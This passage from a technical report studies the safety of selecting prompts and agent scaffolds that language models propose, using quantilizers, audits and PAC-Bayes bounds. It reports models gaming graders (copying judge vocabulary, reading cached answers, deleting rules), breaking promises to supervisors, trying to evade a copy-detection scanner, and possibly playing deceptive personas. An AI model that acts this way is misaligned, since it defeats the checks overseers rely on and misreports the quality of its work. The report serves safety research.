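|---|---|---|---|
| Failed examples only | 8.0 | 33.7 | 1.5 |
| A balance of failures and successes | 7.5 | 28.2 | 2.3 |
| Examples on every second call | 5.2 | 12.6 | 3.3 |
| No examples | 4.5 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| A random sample of examples | 3.6 | 13.3 | 1.3 |

The evidence shown to the proposer changed the outcome considerably, although the final selection rule stayed the same. Showing only failures looks best mainly because of one mathematics dataset. On the other four datasets, the version that alternated between showing examples and showing none, in effect a mixture of two base distributions, had the highest average. Each dataset's result comes from a single search, so small differences mean little.

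*Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) cites earlier evidence that showing successes as well as failures improves prompt optimization, but Zhou and Cheng found no consistent benefit. They also varied the proposer's instructions. Asking it to write down facts and formulas from the examples, instead of forbidding this, raised accuracy by 6.2 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, but lowered it by 2.2 points on olympiad mathematics. The new instructions changed the base distribution, but the experiment doesn't show their effect on b because it measured accuracy, not how often each version wrote harmful drafts.

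### Auditing a base before selection

An engineer can estimate b by sampling drafts and checking each one by hand. The sample should come from the same instructions, filters and removal of duplicates as the real candidates, so that the estimate includes their effects.

Suppose the engineer checks 300 independent drafts and finds none harmful. The probability of this result is (1 − b)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when b is 0.0099, so the audit gives an upper limit on b of about 1% at 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, and call it the rule of three because the limit is close to 3/n for n patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* presents a formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

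A 0.1-quantilizer has a cap of 10, so after this audit the limit on its chance of selecting a harmful draft is 10%. If the audit finds one harmful draft in 300, the limit on b rises to 1.6% and the quantilizer's limit rises to 16%. The table shows how many drafts a clean audit needs.

| Tolerated chance of a harmful pick | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
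| 1% | 600 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Checking only the high scorers takes less work. Suppose the engineer fixes a score threshold in advance that a tenth of drafts reach. Drafts that reach it are samples from the distribution that a 0.1-quantilizer selects from, so 30 clean ones give the same 10% limit directly. The engineer still scores about 300 drafts but inspects only 30. But the result applies only to that score and threshold. If the engineer later corrects the judge model's rubric, this audit is no longer valid, though an audit of the whole base would be.

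An audit counts only the harm that the reviewer can detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and lists how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long as things to check. A prompt that mishandles one ticket in 10,000 will probably look fine after a trial on 50 tickets. If reviewers miss a fifth of harmful drafts at random, the true limit is 1.25% instead of 1%. If they miss one kind of harm every time, the audit gives no limit on that kind.

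A sample is also likely to miss rare, severe harm. If one draft in 10,000 leaks customer records, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a draft. If each leak costs $20 million, these drafts would add $2,000 to the average cost of an unselected draft and up to $20,000 to the average cost of one chosen by a 0.1-quantilizer.

The overall figure can also hide a risky subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule of three separately to groups such as age bands. If 30 of the 300 drafts use a tool that edits customer records, and none of those 30 is harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share within that group is still about 10%. An audit also no longer holds once the provider updates the model or the engineer changes the proposer's instructions.

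### Setting q, n and the temperature

An audited base and a tolerated cost together determine the cap. In the earlier example, 1% of drafts did $20,000 of damage each. If the company will accept an expected cost of $1,000, five times the average for an unselected draft, the cap k can be at most 5. Each rule then has its own setting:

- A quantilizer needs q of at least 1/k, or 0.2. Picking at random from the best five of 25 drafts achieves this.
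- Best-of-n needs n of at most k, or 5.
- Soft best-of-n with more than k drafts, and scores within a range R, needs a temperature of at least R / ln[k(n − 1)/(n − k)]. With 24 drafts and a range of 20 points, that is 11.1 points.

These settings limit harm but may not find many useful drafts. If 10% of drafts are useful, a batch of five contains at least one useful draft only 41% of the time, and a 0.2-quantilizer returns a useful draft at most half the time. Keeping the same limit on harm at q = 0.1 requires b to be at most 0.5%, and showing this takes an audit of 600 drafts that finds no harmful ones. The engineer can estimate g, the share of useful drafts, from the same audit. If 30 of 300 drafts are useful, g is probably between 7% and 14%.

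If the rule instead picks at random from all drafts within, say, five points of the top score, selection can multiply a draft's probability by up to the batch size. In the ticket example, only the policy-citation exploit scores within five points of 95, so this rule would select it whenever it appeared.

Gillen objects to setting q from a tolerated cost, because the designer knows neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose agent than for a ticket classifier, because a company can often put a price on a classifier's mistakes. Gillen proposes deriving q from how reliable the score is, and notes that Taylor had already proved a simpler version.

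*Another view of quantilizers* (2016) applies the optimality theorem to a score whose average error under the base distribution has a known limit. It adds that the designer should take no action if no quantilizer can guarantee a positive result. For a pipeline, this could mean keeping the current configuration when its known quality exceeds the best guarantee.

An engineer can find the best q by starting with the top scorer and widening the selection while the next configuration's score exceeds the quality guaranteed so far. In the ticket example, with an average overstatement of half a point, the engineer would include all the configurations that score 86 and stop at q = 0.2, the best setting in the earlier table, because the rest score only 75. The estimate of the average overstatement need not be precise, because q = 0.2 gives the best guarantee for any value between about 0.2 and 2.4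 points. Above that range, it is best not to select at all (q = 1).

The engineer must still estimate the average overstatement, using drafts whose true quality has been measured carefully. Suppose the average is 0.4 points across 100 such drafts, and no draft can be overstated by more than 20. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% upper limit of 2.8 points, and at that limit the best choice is no selection. With 400 drafts and the same average, the limit is 1.6 points. A 0.2-quantilizer then guarantees an expected true quality of 78.7, compared with 75.7 without selection.

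Gillen's own version replaces the single score with a probability distribution over each option's true quality. The designer measures the probability density this distribution gives to the correct values on validation data, and uses it to derive an upper limit on the average log loss across the base distribution. Once the loss is shifted to be non-negative, selection with a cap of 1/q can multiply its average by at most 1/q. The designer then chooses the selection rule with the best worst-case quality across all possibilities consistent with this looser limit.

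In Gillen's toy examples, the best rule was often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also cut off the highest-scoring options because their estimates were too uncertain. Such a cutoff could exclude a candidate with a suspicious score of 95 without anyone finding the flaw behind it. The method is not ready for a prompt search. Gillen made up the examples' error limits, optimized over every option at once, and had no fast way to do the calculation for a language model's outputs.

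## Which guarantees hold when a language model writes the candidates

The safety case for limited selection comes down to a short argument:

1. An unselected draft does little harm on average.
2. Selection makes no kind of draft more than k times as likely.
3. The selected configuration therefore does at most k times as much harm on average as an unselected draft, which is still little if k is small.

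The argument is valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false. The limit of k depends on how the software draws and picks drafts, so an engineer can guarantee it without knowing anything about the language model that writes them. Whether unselected drafts do little harm is an empirical question about a particular model and request, regardless of the selection rule.

### Whether the cap holds

If ten identical, separate calls to the proposer share no information, best-of-10 has its cap of 10, even when the proposer is hostile.

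A shared memory can break this condition. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played series of text games and kept a memory from one game to the next. Three of the five models cheated. They often needed several games to discover how, and after cheating once they almost always did it again. A proposer that keeps notes between drafts could behave the same way, and clean early drafts would then reveal little about later ones.

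Exploits can also spread through the choice of parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate parent selection until its descendants fill the pool. Its search system, Vesper, has a second agent inspect each candidate's code and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. This may make exploits rarer, but it does not keep the base distribution fixed.

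### Jermyn's analysis and the replies

Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is mainly about the premise that unselected drafts do little harm. A quantilizer needs a distribution that someone could sample many times without getting a bad output, and nobody knows how to write one down. Jermyn instead proposes imitating humans by training a model on their writing, then prompting it with a task and a statement that a good person is about to explain how to do it. The model may still continue the text as someone who wrongly believes they are good.

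Jermyn's quantilizer draws 1/q outputs from a language model and returns the best. With q near 1, it is about as safe as a good person and no more capable. As q shrinks, it returns outputs that are less typical of human writing. The worst possibility Jermyn raises is that the model plays a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and very capable biologist.

The cap limits this risk if the deceptive persona is rare. If one draft in a million comes from it, best-of-100 returns such a draft at most once in 10,000 searches. But an audit of practical size cannot show that such drafts are that rare, and reviewers may well approve a draft that is meant to deceive them. If the model itself is deceptive, every draft may be deceptive, in which case the cap gives no protection.

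Jermyn also objects that drawing 100 outputs gives only 6.6 bits of selection, and that the money may be better spent on training a bigger model for longer. The cost matters less for pipelines, because many pipeline searches already score dozens of drafts.

One reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate people at all, not to make generative models safer. The intended tasks were ones where the training data is safe and light filtering is enough. An engineer running a prompt search faces a similar comparison, between a quantilizer and the usual alternative of hard selection from the same proposer.

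Another reply is that the guarantee disappears unless the hidden cost of each action has an upper limit, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist. Taylor's theorem needs a limit only on the average cost of an unselected draft, but that limit is also hard to establish when most of the cost comes from rare disasters, so the objection still applies.

A commenter also pointed to their own essay, *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, which describes training a model on recorded human attempts at a task, each paired with its reward. Asking the model for an attempt in the top 5% makes it a quantilizer without extra sampling. The essay proposes going beyond human performance by adding the model's own attempts to the training data, which gradually raises the standard for the top 5%.

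The caps multiply across rounds, as in any repeated search. If each new model learned only from the top 5% of the previous model's attempts, three rounds could make a behaviour 20³, or 8,000, times as likely. The essay suggests reserving a fixed share of the training data, such as half, for the original human attempts, but the limit after three rounds would still be about 1,000 times. Jermyn considered the scheme somewhat better than asking directly for a superhuman model, but thought a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous model.

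### Why staying close to an imitation is not enough

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that the argument can fail even when the proposer is trained only to imitate trustworthy people. Training keeps the divergence KL(people‖imitation) small, and selection keeps KL(selected‖imitation) small. Because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, these two bounds do not limit KL(selected‖people).

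Suppose support engineers never close a ticket about a gas smell without reading it, but a model trained on their work does so 0.5% of the time. KL(people‖imitation) is only 0.005 nats, but KL(imitation‖people) is infinite even without selection, because the model does something the engineers never do. A selection rule that can multiply a candidate's probability by up to 10 could raise the rate to 5%. The pipeline engineer therefore has to audit the model itself, because the support engineers' good record does not guarantee that the model will behave as they do.

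Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives more weight to those that take less code. For any event that has never occurred in the imitator's data, such as the first ticket in a new language, each explanation has a rival that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts whatever actions earn the highest possible reward. Both fit the data equally well, so the rival has less weight only because it needs extra code. If that code takes 20 bits, the rivals have about a millionth as much weight as the originals. A system that switches to pursuing reward then diverges from the imitator by at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, over its whole lifetime.

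More training data rules out some surprises but hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows extremely slowly with the amount of data.

The researchers tested part of the argument on a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The open language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitation of human conversation. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play the teacher. The agent earned more reward when a separate model scored the student's replies as more positive. The researchers capped the agent's divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

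The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence left room for many such replies. The agents used much of their budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 20 nats, they also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose Mixtral's own teacher over the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

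A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agents probably diverged more from human behaviour than from the model of it. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of silences, so a small divergence per token is not reassuring. The theorem also assumes that the highest rewards generally come from simple behaviour, which the experiment did not test.

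One round of prompt selection is limited much more tightly than these agents were. Best-of-10 has a divergence of at most 1.40 nats over everything the selected pipeline will ever do. It can make any behaviour at most 10 times as likely, so a one-in-22,000 behaviour stays below one in 2,200. The 20-round search described earlier has a limit of 32 nats, more than either agent's budget. The result is therefore a stronger argument against long searches than against a single round with many candidates.

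### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' solution is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. The table uses invented numbers to show three such models of how an engineer might revise a prompt.

| Revision | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
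| Reword an instruction | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Add a solved example | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Grant access to customer records | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.80, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. If one of the three models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the engineer would. Any divergence limit or cap set relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the engineer.

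The method has substantial drawbacks. The exact version requires too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. The guarantee holds only if the plausible set includes the true model. This requires a cautious setting that keeps many models, which leads to more requests for help, though these become rare in the long run. A system that never does anything its teachers might not do also loses some of the benefit of being more capable than they are.

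Several ordinary language models would work badly as the plausible set for whole prompts, because two models can easily differ by a factor of thousands in the probability they assign to the same 500 words. The lowest probabilities would then add up to almost nothing, and the system would nearly always ask for help. The approach suits short choices better, such as which tools to allow.

### Proposers that write for the grader

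In the examples so far, imitation produced harmful drafts by accident, but a proposer that can see how the grader works may produce them routinely. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search in which a language model rewrote the code around a coding agent and could read the grader's raw error messages. The combined score on the 30 search tasks rose from 46.7 to a perfect 100, but the model had written information about those tasks into the code.

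A proposer does not always need to know the grader to exploit it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a search for prompts that would provoke unsafe answers from a language model. The search also found prompts that made the reward model label safe answers as unsafe, and then favoured them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports similar problems from users of AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs with language models. One program redefined what the length of a list meant. Such exploits remained common even after a critique step had checked the set-up for known loopholes. Both papers describe results after many rounds of search, so they do not show how often a proposer writes exploits before any selection.

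Training may also give a model a general tendency to do what graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures this tendency by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a behaviour and the developers wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference has more influence. The method relies on training because ordinary tests cannot distinguish a model that follows its grader from one that follows its developers when both want the same thing, and a model may recognize an artificial conflict in a prompt as a test.

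The method was applied to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The documents described trivial coding style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence relative to users and developers grew during training. The balance between users and developers changed comparatively little.

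Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to complete the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

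The effect was also larger in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that tampered with coding tests. The grader's preference shifted that version's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

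Højmark and colleagues caution that the o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and that the documents needed many revisions before the method worked reliably. None of the tests had a model write prompts for a pipeline. Still, if a proposer has the same tendency, exploits could be common in its unselected drafts. A cap would then guarantee nothing, as under Wahi's proxy B.

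Hiding the metric from the proposer should help but may not be enough. Some o3 checkpoints reasoned about what a grader would probably check and tailored their answers to it. A proposer asked to improve a ticket classifier could similarly guess that a judge model will read the explanations.

A proposer may also try to conceal misbehavior. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models improve the code around an agent, MiniMax M3 tried to get past a scanner that looked for answers copied from the web. An engineer can at least prevent a proposer from behaving well only during audits by generating all the drafts in identical calls and then choosing at random which ones go to reviewers. The proposer then can't tell from a call whether its draft will be audited.

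### What a language-model prior proves about prompts

A different kind of guarantee concerns the winner's curse. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to explain why prompts tuned heavily on a set of examples often do nearly as well on new ones. The bound compares the selected prompt with a prior, a probability distribution over prompts fixed before anyone sees the examples. The paper uses a language model as the prior.

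Let P(c) be the probability that the language model assigns to prompt c, r(c) the prompt's error rate on n examples, and R(c) its error rate on new inputs of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible prompt satisfies

R(c) ≤ r(c) + √( [ln(1/P(c)) + ln(n/δ) + 2] / (2n − 1) )

The term ln(1/P(c)) is the KL divergence from the prior to a rule that always picks c. A natural-sounding prompt has a higher P(c) and so a tighter bound. The bound covers all prompts at once, so it holds however the engineer found the prompt.

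The researchers tested it on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. A greedy search added whichever word fragment most improved accuracy on the training images. The ImageNet prompts in the table were written by hand.

| Image collection | Error on the examples used | Error on new images | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
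| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | 7.0% | 11.5% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 25.6% | 31.9% |

These bounds are tight by the standards of the field, but most of them rely on thousands of examples. With only 20 images per class, the bound on CIFAR-10 error was 63%, while the actual error was 14%. The theorem also assumes that CLIP was not trained on the images used to tune the prompts. Akinwande and colleagues could not check this because CLIP's training data is not public.

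Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tightened the bound for small samples by first telling the language model what the task was. They searched for the prompt with the best bound, using 150 to 300 comments to classify as hate speech or not, and found "Is this hate speech?" The bound on its error was 47%, and its actual error was 11%. A much longer prompt tuned for accuracy had an error of 14%, but its bound was above 100% and therefore meaningless.

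Pipeline prompts are usually long. If a language model assigns a 650-token prompt a probability of about e⁻² per token, ln(1/P(c)) is 1,300 nats. With 1,000 test tickets and 95% confidence, the bound then allows the true error to exceed the measured error by 81 percentage points. Two other approaches give far better results with the same 1,000 tickets:

- **A fixed batch.** If the proposer writes 80 drafts without seeing the test tickets, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of about 6 points for whichever draft wins, however long the prompts are.
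- **A random pick.** The original PAC-Bayes theorem also covers rules that choose at random, and uses the rule's KL divergence from the prior in place of ln(1/P(c)). With the proposer as the prior, an exact 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of at most 2.3 nats. The allowance for its average error is about 8 points.

The language-model prior is therefore most useful when nobody can list the candidates in advance, as in a search that repeatedly edits a short prompt based on its scores.

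All of these bounds compare a measured score with the score the same evaluator would give on new inputs. They do not test whether the evaluator is right, so a PAC-Bayes bound would hold for the policy-citation prompt's score even though that score is inflated.

A separate certificate can cover the judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds how often a safety judge disagrees with the correct labels, even when the labelled examples used to compute the bound were also used to train the judge. The certificate assumes that the model, system prompt, sampling method and mix of inputs stay the same after certification. A prompt search changes the system prompt, so a certificate based on the old pipeline's answers no longer applies once the new pipeline is deployed.

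A probability cap can avoid this problem. The engineer can collect answers from unselected drafts, with a fresh draft for each ticket, and check the judge's verdicts against trusted labels. If the judge is wrong on at most 0.5% of such answers, its average error rate under a selection rule with a cap of 10 is at most 5%. For a ready-made judge, about 600 checked answers without a mistake are enough to establish the 0.5% limit at 95% confidence. The method of Lamb and colleagues is more useful when the engineer also needs the labels to train the judge.

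### Guarantees and their conditions

| Guarantee | What it requires | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of n for best-of-n, or N/m for a random pick from the top m of N drafts | Each draft, taken alone, follows the same base distribution, and n or N is fixed in advance | The proposer sees earlier drafts or scores, or keeps a memory between calls |
| KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n | The same conditions, and independent drafts | The proposer writes several drafts in one reply |
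| Expected harm at most k times that of an unselected draft | A cap of k, and a limit on the average harm of this proposer's drafts | Exploits are common, or the worst harm is too rare for an audit to find |
| Expected true quality at least the expected score minus k times the average overstatement | A cap of k, and trusted measurements of how far the score overstates unselected drafts | The proposer writes for the grader, so the average overstatement is already large |
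| Behaviour close to that of the people the proposer imitates | A pessimistic imitator whose plausible models include the correct one | Ordinary language models are not pessimistic imitators |
| True error close to measured error, as judged by the same evaluator | Independent test items, and a prior or batch of drafts fixed without using them | The pipeline's model trained on the test items, or a long prompt makes the bound meaningless |
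| A judge's average error rate at most k times its rate on unselected drafts' answers | A cap of k, trusted labels, and the same models and mix of inputs after deployment | The provider updates a model, or customers start sending different requests |

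## Evidence from measured searches over prompts and agent scaffolds

Random and systematic error need different remedies, so the case for softer selection depends on which occurs in real searches. In October 2026, Hu and Tang published detailed measurements of random error from a search in which a language model rewrites its own instructions.

### Models rewriting their own instructions

In each round, the model reads the current instruction and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The search scores these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. It reuses the same selection set in every round, as most such systems do. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 items not used in the search.

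Most runs used the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving the maths problems in GSM8K. Each search began from a one-sentence prompt, such as "Classify the question." A program compared every answer with a known label or number, so there was no judge model to exploit.

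In some runs, the researchers scored every draft on the held-out items, which shows how good the proposer's drafts are before any selection. The first rewrite often helped, and on TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round drafts beat the original sentence. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of drafts improved on the current instruction, and the average draft lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. A 14-billion-parameter proposer did little better in these rounds.

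These percentages roughly estimate g, the share of useful drafts, for a base made of rewrites. With the 7-billion-parameter model on TREC, about 15% of later drafts were improvements. Even with perfect scores, a 0.3-quantilizer over such drafts would, at least half the time, pick a draft no better than the current instruction. An engineer who selects softly at this stage should therefore compare the pick with the current instruction before switching.

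Hu and Tang pre-registered the main study's design and hypotheses before the first run. Each condition had eight searches. The four failed examples came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows results for the plain rule, greedy acceptance, which keeps any top scorer that beats the current instruction.

| Model size and task | Held-out gain: 16 items, 256 items | Excess of final score over held-out accuracy: 16 items, 256 items |
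|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7, 24.2 | 17.3, 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0, 20.4 | 16.6, 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6, −0.5 | 13.2, 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5, 3.1 | 19.6, 4.9 |

The searches' own final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items in the selection set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, searches with 16 items raised their own score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. Larger selection sets produced better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on the other two tasks.

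### Stricter acceptance rules

If most rewrites are harmful and the scores are noisy, it seems sensible to require stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tested three such rules. Select-then-confirm chooses a draft using half of the items and accepts it only if it beats the current instruction on the other half. The Bayes gate uses a pilot study's estimate of how good drafts usually are, and accepts a draft only if its expected true gain is positive. The McNemar test is a standard significance test on the items where two versions disagree. The table combines the four model-and-task settings, with 32 searches per rule and 16 selection items.

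| Rule | Average held-out gain | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that lowered held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 7.2 | 69 | 19 |
| Select-then-confirm | 5.6 | 31 | 5 |
| Bayes gate | 5.0 | 50 | 15 |
| McNemar test | 2.0 | 3 | 0 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The McNemar test avoided harmful changes mainly by rejecting nearly every change, including those that produced large early gains on TREC. The Bayes gate and select-then-confirm did worse than greedy acceptance, though the differences could be chance. If the Bayes gate had improved results by about three points on average, the study would probably have detected it.

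Greedy acceptance may also become stricter by itself. Once an instruction has been accepted because of a lucky score, later drafts have to beat that inflated score on the same items. After 11 to 20 rounds with 16 items, the current instruction's score was inflated by 13.6 points on average. Hu and Tang could not tell how many real improvements this blocked.

All these rules determine when to accept the leading draft, and none picks at random among high-scoring drafts. The experiment therefore does not test soft selection, though it does show that caution does not automatically improve a search.

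### Reported and real gains in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang then ran GEPA and MIPROv2 using a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model to write the prompts. They ran five searches per condition. For the searches with only 16 validation items, the table compares the gain in validation score with the gain on the 600 held-out items.

| Search | Task | Gain in validation score | Held-out gain |
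|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA from a one-sentence prompt | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA from a one-sentence prompt | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA from a one-sentence prompt | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA from its own best earlier prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA from its own best earlier prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | about 11 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 |

The first three rows show GEPA after 1,000 scored runs of the pipeline. The problem is more serious when the search starts from a strong prompt, because nearly all of the apparent improvement is then error. With 256 validation items, the same GEPA searches from strong prompts showed gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points, of which 0.8 and 1.9 points, respectively, were real.

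Larger validation sets made the scores more accurate but did not always produce better prompts. After 2,250 runs, GEPA had found 91 prompts with 16 validation items and nine with 256, and the final prompts were about equally good on held-out items. The smaller set allowed much more searching for the same money. MIPROv2 tried the same number of combinations with both set sizes, so the larger set cost 16 times as much to use, but it raised the held-out gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

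A search can find a better prompt even with a small validation set. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that chose a prompt using only 24 tasks. That prompt beat the original by 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks covering different topics.

### Why random error alone does not justify a softer choice

Drawing at random from the leading candidates, instead of taking the top scorer, shrinks these overstatements. But it also lowers expected quality if the errors are purely random and similarly distributed across candidates.

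Suppose the true accuracies of four drafts have a standard deviation of 7 points, as in many of the TREC runs, and scoring each draft on 16 items adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 6 points. The table assumes both are normally distributed and measures leads from the batch average.

| Choice | Lead used to judge the draft | Expected true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer, 16 items | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
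| Random pick from the top two, 16 items | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Top scorer, 16 items, lead shrunk | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Top scorer, 64 items | 7.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

The random pick lowers true accuracy by two points, and most of the overstatement remains. Multiplying the measured lead by 49/(49 + 36), the fraction from Hu and Tang's formula, removes the overstatement without changing the choice. Using four times as many items does improve the choice.

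The result does not depend on normal distributions. Given everything the engineer knows, the expected quality of a random pick is a weighted average of the candidates' expected qualities, and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. When some scores are known to be noisier than others, the top scorer may not be the best candidate, but the engineer can shrink the noisier scores more and then take the highest. A draft that scored 88 on a handful of items may then rank below one that scored 84 on hundreds.

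Hu and Tang's data support shrinking measured leads within a single round. With 16 items, the winner's true lead over its batch was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. Shrinking the measured leads by a fraction estimated from the search's logs brought their average to within 0.6 points of the true value, compared with 5.0 points without shrinking.

Shrinking works less well over a whole search, because the drafts share errors that build up on a reused selection set. It nearly removed the average bias in the reported gain, but the average for an individual model and task could still be off by up to 8.5 points. Scoring only the original and current instructions on 64 unused items was more reliable. It removed the average bias and cut the root mean square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 evaluations, about a tenth as many as a search with 16 selection items.

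Softening starts to help when errors concentrate among the top scorers. Suppose 5% of the drafts in the four-draft example are exploits that always score highest. Taking the top scorer returns an exploit 19% of the time, and picking at random from the top two returns one 10% of the time. The random pick gives higher expected accuracy if an exploit is more than 14 points worse than the average honest draft. If only 1% of drafts are exploits, the gap must be more than about 92 points. When exploits are rare, softening is therefore worthwhile mainly if an exploit can do much more damage than a wrong answer, such as leaking customer records.

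### Systematic errors in production

Wahi's production report gives examples of such errors from several months of automated prompt searches for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review, with ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases. The pass rates come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but the main effects are large.

The prompt mentioned earlier that copied a judge's vocabulary came from a compliance suite. The copying raised its pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. The judge compared the pipeline's explanations with those of human reviewers and overweighted certain standard terms, so the search made every explanation open with boilerplate full of those terms.

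In early runs of another suite, agents found files with cached results from previous tests, read the expected answer for the current case and copied it. They scored 100% on 47 cases, while the same configuration scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. Across six suites, runs with access to the answers always scored 100%, and clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. A badly written test case exposed the cheating, because it required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no agent would have done without copying the answer. Wahi now plants such impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a warning sign.

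A third case began with a bug in the reference labels. Software that imported human feedback had marked some violations as acceptable, including contracts without required tax clauses. The pipeline correctly flagged the missing clauses and lost points for it, so the search deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

Soft selection would have helped unevenly in these cases. If a single draft in a batch of 50 had used the judge's vocabulary, a random pick from the top five would have returned it 20% of the time instead of always. With the cached answers, every candidate that could read the files would score 100%, so no rule based on the scores could separate good configurations from bad ones. The label bug would penalize any draft that kept the tax rules, and a random pick from the top tenth might contain only drafts without them. The evaluator needed repair in both the cached-answer and label-bug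 cases.

The usual held-out check would not reveal such faults either. On the largest suite, one round of improvement raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the cases used in the search and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. This is fair evidence that the prompt was not overfitted to individual cases. But the same judge scored both sets, so a prompt that led the judge to score outputs too highly would raise both pass rates.

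The report also gives a rough idea of how often a proposer writes dangerous drafts. In about 50 rounds of search, simple text checks rejected three drafts that told the pipeline to read files or run commands, and the gutted judge rubric described earlier was a fourth dangerous draft. The proposer wrote these drafts after feedback from earlier rounds, so four in 50 is not a true base rate. If it were, a cap of 10 would allow selection to return such a draft up to 80% of the time. The text checks removed the three drafts before scoring and used almost no resources.

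### Searches over agent scaffolds

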